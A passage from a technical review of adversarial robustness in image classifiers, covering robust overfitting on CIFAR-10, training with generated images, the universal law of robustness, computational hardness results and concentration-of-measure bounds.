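Experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide network until it classified essentially all the attacked training images correctly. Its accuracy was 47% on attacked test images and about 87% on clean ones, so most of the failure to generalise was specific to attacks.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy on test images during training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end. They named this decline robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, test accuracy usually keeps improving even after a network fits its training set perfectly.

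Robust overfitting also appeared on other data sets. Robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet. Robust overfitting affected TRADES as well. When Rice and colleagues stopped Mądry's original method at its best point, it slightly outperformed the published TRADES result under the same attack. Much of the apparent progress from changing the loss function had therefore come from stopping early.

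The large gap in robust accuracy between training and test images is evidence against a shortage of capacity, because a network that could represent too narrow a range of functions would also have failed on the attacked training images. But a network large enough to be robust near each of 50,000 training images may still be too small to be robust near every image it could be given. Rice and colleagues found some evidence of this, since wider networks had higher robust accuracy on test images even though they also overfitted.

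They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18. Early stopping gave 53.3% robust accuracy. Stronger weight decay, blanking out parts of images and blending pairs of images each came within half a point of that at best, and all did worse than early stopping if training continued to the end. Only extra unlabelled images brought a clear improvement, to 59.8%.

### What theory predicts about the gap

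Overfitting is not always harmful, even in adversarial training. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified transformer with two layers. Each of their artificial images has one patch that carries the class signal, μ, while the other patches are pure noise. They prove that adversarial training can drive the loss on attacked training images almost to zero and still give a small robust test error, at most

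exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

Here C is a constant, d is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and τ is the attack budget for each patch. The bound is low when the signal is strong. It rises as the budget approaches the length of the signal, because the attacker can then almost erase the signal.

The theorem's conditions are far from those of CIFAR-10. It requires the patch dimension to grow faster than the square of the number of training images. For 50,000 images that square is 2.5 billion, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The signal must also be at right angles to the noise and take the same form in every image of a class. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with work by Hao and Zhang (2024), who showed that regression models fitted to noisy data can become much more sensitive to small changes in the input.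 The theorem shows that fitting attacked training images need not ruin robustness, but it does not predict that CIFAR-10 networks will stay robust when they fit such images.

Other results limit the gap between training and test error without requiring such high dimensions. *S2O* (2026) uses a bound by Xiao and colleagues for fully connected networks with ReLU activations. Leaving out a small term, the gap is at most proportional to

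√( (B + ε)² · n² · h · ln(nh) · Φ / (γ² · m) )

where m is the number of training images, n the number of layers and h their width. B limits the size of the inputs, γ is the margin by which the network must get training images right, and Φ grows with the size of the weights. Four times as many images halve the bound. But this is only an upper limit, so it cannot prove that a network needs more images, and it assumes that all of them come from the same distribution as the test images.

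Its dependence on network size also seems too pessimistic. *Concave Certificates* tested small convolutional networks that had trained on 1,000 MNIST images.

The gap did not grow sharply with depth or width, but it did grow when the images were shrunk from 784 pixels to 196 (*Concave Certificates*, 2026). In the Gaussian problem, by contrast, fewer dimensions would have made robustness easier to learn. The square-root rule may not apply to real images, because neighbouring pixels are not independent noisy measurements.

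*PRBench* (2025) compares adversarial training with methods that use randomly drawn perturbations. Its analysis finds that, if the ordinary loss is smooth and changes at a limited rate, adversarial training has an extra source of test error that the random methods avoid. This source is linked to robust overfitting. The result helps explain why training on worst-case perturbations overfits more, but it does not estimate how many training images would eliminate the overfitting.

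### Attempts to supply more data

Labelled photographs are expensive, but the extra images may not need labels. Robustness mostly requires a network's prediction to stay the same near each image, and an ordinary classifier can already supply the label it should predict. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that this approach works in the Gaussian problem. With enough unlabelled examples, robustness there requires no more labelled examples than ordinary accuracy does.

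They used an ordinary classifier to label the extra images, as the DeepMind group later did. With 500,000 unlabelled images, a WRN-28-10 reached 62.5% robust accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network, which has a slightly different architecture. In the 2020 DeepMind experiments, which kept the architecture fixed and measured robustness with AutoAttack, the same images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES by 7.5 points.

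SVHN allows a direct test of how much the labels matter, because it comes with 531,000 additional labelled images. At a budget of 4/255, Carmon and colleagues measured 75.3% robust accuracy without these images, 86.0% with the images but not their labels, and 86.4% with both. The images alone gave nearly all the benefit. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones gave.

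Another approach is to get more variety from the existing images. Earlier attempts had failed, but Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that augmentation helps when combined with weight averaging. Their best method, CutMix, replaces part of one image with part of another.

Averaging the weights of network versions from different points in training works roughly like a vote among them, which helps most when the versions are equally accurate but make different mistakes. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level late in training, and on the 10,000 test images, each of three versions made about 888 errors that neither of the others made. With ordinary cropping, robust overfitting made the later versions worse, so including more of them eventually lowered the averaged network's accuracy.

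In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) instead created new images with DDPM, a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. An ordinary classifier then labelled the generated images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and reached 70.69%.

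The table compares these methods on two fixed architectures. The starting points are 54.4% for the WRN-28-10 and 57.1% or 57.2% for the WRN-70-16.

| Added to the 50,000 images | WRN-28-10 | Gain in points | WRN-70-16 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix, with weight averaging | 57.50% | 3.06 | 60.07% | 2.90 |
| 1 million DDPM images | 60.73% | 6.29 | 63.58% | 6.44 |
| 100 million DDPM images, longer training | 63.38% | 8.94 | 66.10% | 8.96 |
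| 1 million EDM images | 63.35% | 8.98 | 65.54% | 8.40 |
| 20 million (WRN-28-10) or 50 million (WRN-70-16) EDM images, longer training | 67.31% | 12.94 | 70.69% | 13.55 |

Longer training accounts for part of the gains in two of the rows, although it would not have helped without the generated images. The gain from DDPM to EDM also includes the effects of two other changes by Wang and colleagues. They added label smoothing, which contributed about half a point, and conditioned the generator on class, which contributed about 0.9 points.

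### Why generated images help

With 500,000 EDM images, a WRN-28-10 reached 62.76%, almost the same as the 62.80% that the 2020 DeepMind recipe achieved with additional real photographs. Any benefit from generated images is surprising, because the generator and the labelling classifier are trained only on CIFAR-10's training set and so cannot add new observations.

The generator, the labelling classifier and the robust network together form one learning algorithm, whose input is 50,000 labelled images. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every algorithm, so if those images contained too little information for 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, no generator trained on them could have made it possible. The images therefore contained enough information for 70.69%, and for the 74.97% of the later transformer that used the same generated set, but earlier adversarial training had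 failed to extract it.

Part of the explanation is that the labels were never scarce. The classifier that labelled the DDPM images has no resistance to attacks, but it is 95.68% accurate on CIFAR-10's test set. Training on its labels transfers what it has learned about the classes, and adversarial training makes the new model's predictions more stable around each generated image. Even when Gowal and colleagues used a classifier with only 74.47% accuracy, the WRN-28-10 reached 58.15%, almost four points above its accuracy without generated images.

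Generated images also fill in places between and beyond the training images. To measure this, the same group took 10,000 images from each source and used another network's internal features to find each image's nearest neighbour, which could be a training image, a test image or another image from the same source. Ideally, the three kinds of neighbour would be equally common. The table also gives the FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better.

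| Source | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to its own kind | FID | Robust accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blends of two training images | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 7.71 | – |
| Random Gaussian images | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
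| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Blended images stay close to the training set, which may be why they help so little. DDPM comes nearest to the ideal balance and gives the highest robust accuracy, although StyleGAN2 has a better FID. This evidence is suggestive, because it covers just five generators and uses a rough measure of distance, but it favours variety over realism alone.

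Generated images can help even when they are unrealistic. The Gaussian images are blurs of colour that match only the mean and covariance of each class's pixel values, yet they added 0.93 points. Gowal and colleagues explain this with a theorem about networks of unlimited capacity. Such a network can become as robust as if it had trained on the true distribution if three conditions hold: the labelling classifier is right on all realistic images, the generator never produces images that fool that classifier, and every kind of realistic image has some chance of being generated. Unrealistic images then do no harm because the network has enough capacity to fit them too. A network with limited capacity needs generated images that closely match the real ones.

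They tested this by treating BigGAN images as the real data. The training set was 99% Gaussian blurs and 1% BigGAN images. As the BigGAN images covered more of the ten classes, large networks improved more than small ones. With all ten covered, a WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of a ResNet-18. Greater capacity can therefore partly make up for a poor generator.

Another possible explanation is prior knowledge, which matches the exception that Schmidt and colleagues allowed for. A diffusion model's design biases it towards some kinds of image, and this bias may suit photographs better than a classifier's does. Its images would then carry that knowledge into adversarial training. The large differences between generators trained on the same 50,000 images fit this explanation, but none of these experiments separates the effect of a generator's design from the quality and variety of its images.

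Finally, a larger training set is harder to memorise. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of EDM images. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at its highest point during training and at the end of training.

| Generated images | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
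| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears with about 500,000 generated images. Early stopping already prevents this late decline in robust accuracy, but the extra images also led to better solutions. Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint rose by about nine points as the number of generated images increased from zero to a million.

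### Where more images stop helping

In the same experiment, going from 1 million to 50 million images raised the best robust accuracy by only 1.2 points. Robust accuracy on the training images fell as the set grew, as one would expect if the network could no longer fit them all. Wang and colleagues concluded that the WRN-28-10 lacked the capacity to use so many images, and they used the WRN-70-16 for their best result.

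Short training also limited the smaller network's robust accuracy. With 20 million images and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised its final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%, with no sign of overfitting. The last 400 epochs added only 0.13 points.

Improving the quality of generated images might still increase robustness when adding more images does not. When Wang and colleagues used only five denoising steps in EDM, the images had an FID of 35.54 and the WRN-28-10 reached 57.78% robust accuracy. With 20 steps, the FID fell to 1.82 and robust accuracy rose to 63.35%. Most of that gain came from increasing the steps from five to ten, which gave 62.81%. Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate how much a perfect generator would add.

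Augmentation beyond ordinary cropping and flipping no longer helps once generated images are added to the training data. With a million generated images, CutMix lowered the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%, and none of the five augmentation methods that Wang and colleagues tried beat cropping and flipping. CutMix had helped when varied images were scarce, but once a generator supplied them, network size and training length became the tighter constraints.

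## The view that networks are too small or robust ones too hard to find

If a WRN-28-10 is too small to make full use of 50 million generated images, the main obstacle may be the network rather than the data. A robust classifier may need far more weights than current networks have. Alternatively, a network of practical size might be robust with the right weights, but no training method could find them in a reasonable time. Theorists have proved that both obstacles exist in artificial problems, but it is much less certain that either limits robust accuracy on photographs.

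### The universal law of robustness

The best-known result about network size is in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021). It concerns a model's Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast the output can change as the input changes. Moving an image by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r, so a model with a small L resists small perturbations.

Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions, and fits them more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must then satisfy

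L ≥ √(nd/p)

Fitting n labels takes only about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. But fitting them with a Lipschitz constant L of about 1 takes about nd parameters, which is the number of values in a training set of n inputs with d dimensions each.

The law requires some noise in the labels, parameters that are not astronomically large, and data that satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. A distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t,

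P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

In other words, a smooth function of many variables takes nearly the same value on almost all the data. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere or cube have this property when scaled to a typical size of about 1. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The proof is easiest to follow when every label is a coin flip, +1 or −1. Suppose a function f with Lipschitz constant L is fixed before looking at the data. Its average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. By isoperimetry, f reaches +1 on at most a fraction 2 · exp(−d/(2cL²)) of all inputs. With d = 3,072, L = 10 and c = 1, that is less than one input in two million. To fit the data, f must reach +1 on every training example with that label, which is about half of them. Leaving out constants, the probability that it does so is at most exp(−nd/L²).

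But training can choose among many functions. A network with p weights of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^(32p) functions, so the probability that any of the smooth ones fits the data is at most 2^(32p) · exp(−nd/L²). This is negligible unless p is at least comparable to nd/L², and rearranging that condition gives the law. For real-valued weights, Bubeck and Sellke count the points of a fine grid instead.

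The law cannot be improved much when L is about 1, because a function that puts a smooth bump of the right height at each training example fits all the labels and needs only n(d + 1) numbers to record the examples and their labels. This function is zero away from those examples, so it is useless for classifying anything new. Compressing a large robust network into a small one does not avoid the law unless the large network is exponentially large.

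### What the law gives for CIFAR-10

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5 × 10^8. A WRN-70-16 already has more weights than that, at 267 million. With 500 million images, nd would be about 1.5 × 10^12, over 5,000 times the number of weights. The table gives the resulting bounds on L, ignoring constants. The last column replaces 3,072 with 40, for reasons explained below.

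| Training images | nd | √(nd/p) for a WRN-70-16 | The same with d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^8 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 50 million | 1.5 × 10^11 | 24 | 2.7 |
| 500 million | 1.5 × 10^12 | 76 | 8.7 |

These numbers do not predict robust accuracy. The bound is about 30 times larger in the second row than in the first, yet the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 rose from about 57% to 70.69% when Wang and colleagues added 50 million generated images.

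The main reason is that the law applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law can be avoided by stopping training before that stage, and they cite the early-stopping results of Rice and colleagues as support. A network trained on tens of millions of images never fits the attacked training set closely.

CIFAR-10 also has little noise to fit. The full bound includes a factor η/σ, where σ² is the variance of the noise and η is how far the training error falls below σ². Bubeck and Sellke suggest using the error rate of good ordinary classifiers as a stand-in for the noise. That rate is about 0.5% for CIFAR-10. With two-class labels, this makes the factor at most 0.14 and reduces the bound of 76 to about 11. Images from DDPM have no noise in this sense, because a classifier assigned each one a fixed label. The formal theorem also requires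 a minimum sample size, which 50,000 images meet only if at least a fifth of the labels are wrong.

Another problem is choosing the dimension. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, and hope that the law holds with this smaller effective dimension. They warn that the right value is uncertain, partly because data confined to a small region can behave as if they had more dimensions.

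The network size that the law implies for ImageNet depends on the assumed dimension of the data. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet model needs at least 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, compared with 10^8 to 10^9 in the robust networks of the time. They call this reasoning highly speculative, and it assumes an effective dimension of a few thousand. If the dimension is instead 40, then with 14 million images nd is only 5.6 × 10^8, which is about the size of existing networks.

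They also compare the law with Mądry's experiments on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law gives 1 to 10 million parameters for effective dimensions between 15 and 150. That is closer to the experimental results than the 60,000 parameters suggested by counting images, but the range is wide enough to make this a weak test.

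The data may not satisfy isoperimetry either. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this condition, but the bound then loses its factor of d and becomes √(n/p). With 500 million images, the bound is 1.4 instead of 76. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) keeps the original bound for a broader family of distributions with heavier tails, provided that its measure of model size, which exceeds the number of parameters, is at most 61 times the number of training examples. A WRN-70-16 has over 5,000 parameters for each original CIFAR-10 image, so only a weaker bound applies when it is trained on those images alone.

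Finally, L is the steepest slope anywhere, including places where no image lies, so it is not the same as robust accuracy. The law also measures distance with the Euclidean norm, while the usual CIFAR-10 attack uses ℓ∞. Having enough parameters does not guarantee a small L. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* finds that random-features models, which train only the last layer on top of fixed random ones, are not robust at any size, but some models that approximate the training of two-layer networks do reach the level the law permits.

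### The conjecture for two-layer networks

The universal law grew out of a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2021) in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks*. They conjectured that a network with one hidden layer of m neurons that fits n generic examples has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m), however large its weights. A smooth fit would therefore need roughly one neuron per example. Such a network has about md weights, so the universal law gives the same rate, but it assumes a limit on the size of the weights. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) also proved the conjecture under that assumption.

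Without the limit, a single parameter with unlimited digits could encode many functions, so the number of parameters would no longer restrict the number of functions a network can represent. Bubeck and Sellke used this trick to build a three-layer network that violates the law.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proves the conjecture for two-layer networks with ReLU or any other piecewise-linear activation, up to one logarithmic factor, however large the weights are. Each ReLU neuron folds the function along a flat surface. Folds along different surfaces cannot cancel, and a function with Lipschitz constant L can change slope by at most 2L at a fold. A function computed with enormous weights can therefore also be written with bounded weights, so the counting argument applies again. The version without the logarithm is still open,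 as are many cases with smooth activations.

### Tasks where robustness needs a larger model

The universal law concerns fitting a training set, but robust accuracy is measured on new examples, which other theorems address. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a task in which the label is +1 or −1, and each coordinate equals the label with probability 0.51 and has the opposite sign otherwise. With 100,000 coordinates and a label of +1, their sum averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign almost always gives the right label. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000, more than enough to reverse its sign.

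Nakkiran proved that, for one task, every linear classifier fails on at least a fixed share of attacked examples, however many coordinates there are. Rounding the coordinates first undoes the attack, as in the similar problem from Schmidt and colleagues, so the failure comes from using linear models. These models also gain clean accuracy and lose robust accuracy as they use more coordinates, although the task doesn't require this trade-off.

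Rounding takes little computation, but another of Nakkiran's tasks takes exponential time to solve robustly. The input is a random string of bits, z, and the label is g(z), where g is a function that no fast algorithm can predict better than by guessing. One extra coordinate also reveals the label, but so weakly that the attacker is allowed to erase the signal. An ordinary classifier can read that coordinate and always be right, while a robust one has to compute g. Nakkiran considers such a distribution unlikely in nature and suggests a milder version, in which g is hard only for networks of a particular size.

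Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, found that robust classification can require networks whose size grows exponentially with the data's dimension, even when the data look much easier to classify. In a simple picture of such data, points form a grid on a tabletop, each raised slightly if its label is +1 and lowered slightly if it is −1. The tabletop separates the classes perfectly, and neighbouring points are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. But an attacker can push every point back onto the tabletop, where only its position in the grid reveals its label.

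The labels can follow any pattern, so a robust classifier must in effect store a label for nearly every grid point. With ten points along each axis, a two-dimensional grid has 100 points and a ten-dimensional grid has 10^10. A network with a given number of weights can produce only a limited number of patterns, so for some patterns, its robust error stays above a fixed level unless the network grows exponentially with the dimension.

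Li and colleagues conjecture that the low robust accuracy of real networks has the same cause, a lack of expressive power that better algorithms would not fix. But CIFAR-10 cannot resemble the grid very closely. On a large grid with random labels, any network of practical size would do little better than guess under attack. The best CIFAR-10 networks classify about 75% of images correctly under attack, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

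They also consider data that vary in only k independent ways. For some arrangement of the classes, the required number of weights is still exponential in k. Leaving out a constant, it is at least

(2s · √(d/k))^(−k/2)

where 2s is the distance between the classes. Robustness at 8/255 needs s to be at least about 8/255, and larger values make the bound weaker. For d = 3,072 and s = 8/255, the formula gives about 160,000 weights if k is 40, and about 10^23 if k is 100. Present networks easily exceed the first number and could never reach the second. Estimates of k for photographs are too rough to decide between them, and the formula describes the worst arrangement of classes, which photographs need not have.

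### Memorising the attacked training images

Robust accuracy on a training set requires far fewer weights. Li and colleagues proved that nd weights are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the classes are well separated. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) describes a classifier that shows how little robust training accuracy can achieve. The classifier returns a training image's stored label for any input within the attack budget of that image, and an ordinary classifier's answer for any other input.

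This combination correctly classifies every attacked training image and is accurate on clean test images, but attacks on test images still defeat it. It needs only about nd more weights than the ordinary classifier, or 1.5 × 10^8 for CIFAR-10. That is also the size at which the universal law permits a smooth fit. A network that large can represent either the smooth fit or this combination, so reaching the threshold does not ensure robustness on new images.

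Real networks can fit attacked training images with fewer weights. Li and Li adversarially trained 34-layer WideResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on the training images rose from 64.19% at width 1 to 79.82% at width 2, 97.37% at width 5 and 99.57% at width 10. The widest network, a WRN-34-10, has about 46 million weights. A network of that size is therefore large enough to fit the original training set, so its size could limit robust accuracy only on new images.

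Training may also favour memorisation even when a robust rule is available. Li and Li analysed a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images in which one patch carries the class signal and the rest are noise. The attack can change the signal but not the noise. The network at first learns part of the signal, but then stalls because the attack cancels almost all the benefit of learning more. It then memorises the noise in each training image. By the end, it makes almost no errors on clean test images or attacked training images, but misclassifies at least about half of attacked test images.

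Zhang, Ding and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for a similar artificial problem, in which a transformer fitted the attacked training images and stayed robust. The difference is partly explained by the attack budget. Li and Li let the attacker remove almost all of the signal, while Zhang and colleagues' bound is useful only when a good part of it survives. In Li and Li's simulation, the budget equals the full strength of the signal, so no classifier could beat guessing on attacked test images. The network's 17.5% robust test accuracy is therefore little evidence about which solutions training tends to produce.

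*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives another reason not to attribute poor robustness to network size alone. It compared three ordinary trained networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The networks' decision boundaries were much simpler and passed closer to the data, which made the networks easier to attack. But the paper shows that a more complicated boundary does not always require a richer family of models, as measured by VC dimension (the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way). So a network may be large enough to represent a robust boundary and still learn a simpler one.

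### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, considered four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They proved that finding a robust classifier can take too much computation even when one exists and a modest number of examples would be enough to identify it.

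In their task, almost every direction in a high-dimensional space contains only Gaussian noise. A few hidden directions contain two well-separated classes, but both classes match many of the averages of Gaussian noise. An algorithm that learns from averages therefore gets almost no information about which directions separate the classes. A simple linear feature also separates the classes, but a small perturbation can destroy it.

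The proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only by querying approximate averages. These include gradient descent, because the gradient of the loss is an average over training examples. Any such algorithm needs an exponential number of queries to learn a robust classifier for this task, even if the averages it receives are extremely precise.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to all polynomial-time algorithms by adding an assumption from cryptography. The two classes are random bits and bits from a generator based on the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart quickly, but an efficient algorithm without them can do little better than guess. As in Nakkiran's task, an extra coordinate reveals the label until an attacker erases it.

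Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that the efficient classifier in this construction tolerates only a small, constant number of altered bits. They fixed this with error-correcting codes, which recover a message after part of it has changed. Their version has an efficient classifier that tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, but learning it is still infeasible. Their result assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

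Conversely, Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn, one can use the task to build a one-way function, and from that a method of encryption. They would find it "very surprising" if classifying images turned out to be a source of cryptography. Their optimistic interpretation is therefore that where a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can find it, and researchers need to discover that algorithm.

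This reasoning leaves open some ways that robust networks could be hard to find. The result applies only if a single efficient attacker can defeat every efficient learner, so a task could be hard in a weaker sense without producing any cryptography. An algorithm also counts as efficient if its computation grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, even if it needs more computation than anyone could supply.

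### How closely photographs resemble these tasks

All the exponential results rely on data in which an easy feature gives the label until an attacker removes it, and what remains is an arbitrary table, a hard function or a cipher, chosen to be difficult. Photographs contain fragile features too, but nobody designed the rest of the image to hide its label. Both Nakkiran and Degwekar et al. cite human vision as a sign that robust image classifiers exist. This is evidence against the cryptographic cases applying to images, but it does not indicate how large an artificial network would have to be.

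Adversarial training's performance is further evidence. In the cryptographic tasks, no efficient learner does meaningfully better than chance under attack. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, gradient-based training already reaches about 75%. Existing methods can therefore learn most of the task, but some of the images that networks still get wrong could depend on features that are much harder to represent or find.

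Nakkiran's milder version, in which the robust features are too hard only for networks of a certain size, fits the experiments better. It predicts that larger networks will do better, and they did for Gowal and colleagues and for Wu and colleagues, although the gains were only a few points. Wu and colleagues also had difficulty finding good weights for their transformer, but switching to the Lion optimizer was enough to overcome it, which would not have happened if the difficulty were cryptographic.

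## The view that no classifier could do much better

Too little data, too small a network or too hard a search can explain the limits of adversarial training only if a much more robust CIFAR-10 classifier exists. If none does, better training cannot close most of the gap between 75% and 100%. People who think none exists cite the geometry of high-dimensional space, tasks in which accuracy and robustness conflict, and images whose labels are uncertain.

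### Why errors lie close to most points in high dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to identify which of two spheres a random point lay on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a small ReLU network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet a PGD attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

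The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction one calls north. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. Suppose a classifier's errors form a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the sphere. The cap must begin 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.104, so a typical point is only about 0.1 away from an error. Other shapes are no better, because a cap is the region of a given size that lies farthest, on average, from the rest of the sphere. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, this gives approximately

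average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Doubling the distance in the example would mean cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000. In 3,072 dimensions, the distance for a 1% error rate is just 0.042.

Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs, and all came close to this bound. They concluded that a network can become much more robust on this task only by making fewer ordinary errors. One of the designs computes a weighted sum of 500 squares, and it is perfect only if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, 325 of the weights were outside that range, but the network's estimated error rate was about 10^−20 because the wrong weights cancel out for a typical point. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the same design learned all 500 weights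 correctly and had no adversarial examples, which is consistent with the bound because it limits only classifiers that make some errors.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for a cube, which is closer to the case of images. If each colour value is scaled to run from 0 to 1, every CIFAR-10 image is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random example of that class is misclassified, or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a point with a different answer, with probability at least

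1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, on a scale where evenly spread points have a density of 1. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%. A distance of 1 is small, since two random points in this cube are about 23 apart. A change of that size, spread evenly over all the colour values, would move each by less than 5 of its 255 steps. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) states the result in terms of the average squared change per value, which can shrink towards zero as the dimension grows.

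The theorem does not carry over to the usual CIFAR-10 attack, partly because that attack uses the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose two classes divide the cube in half according to whether one value is above 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move that value by only 0.031, and changing the other 3,071 values does not help, so the attack succeeds on just 6.3% of points. Shafahi and colleagues' sharper version of the bound also gives 6.3%, so no stronger guarantee is possible for this case.

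The theorem also requires the data to be spread out. At ε = 1, the guarantee disappears once U exceeds about 3,400, which happens if a class fills less than 1/3,400 of the cube. Photographs fill a far smaller fraction, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours and almost every point in the cube looks like static.

Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged MNIST digits to show that higher dimension alone does not make robust classification harder. Replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the dimension, but it also doubles both the ℓ2 size of the images and the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier. They also found that, even after adversarial training, CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than networks for enlarged digits with almost the same number of input values. They suspected that CIFAR-10's more complex images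 lower the fundamental limit. But the comparison used 2018 adversarial training, and CIFAR-10 networks have become much more robust since, so part of the difference came from the networks.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if most of some class's probability lies in a very small volume. In 3,072 dimensions, reducing a ball's radius by 1% leaves 0.99^3072 of its volume, or about 4 parts in 10^14. Only points far enough inside a class's region are safe from attack, so nearly all of the class's examples must lie in a similarly tiny core. Photographs probably meet this condition, but it does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small volume.

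### Estimates for real images

Mathematicians call the effect behind these theorems concentration of measure. In a space with this property, any set that contains, say, 1% of the data lies within a short distance of almost all the rest. The effect is strongest when the data are spread over many independent directions. Mahloujifar and two co-authors had earlier extended the sphere result to every distribution with this property. If a classifier gets a share α of the data wrong, its robust error has a lower bound that depends on how regions containing that share grow when expanded by the attack budget. The bound is the share of the data inside the region that grows least, measured after the expansion.

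In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) then searched for slow-growing regions in real data sets. For ℓ∞ attacks, they grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They chose the boxes using training images and measured the region's growth on test images. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

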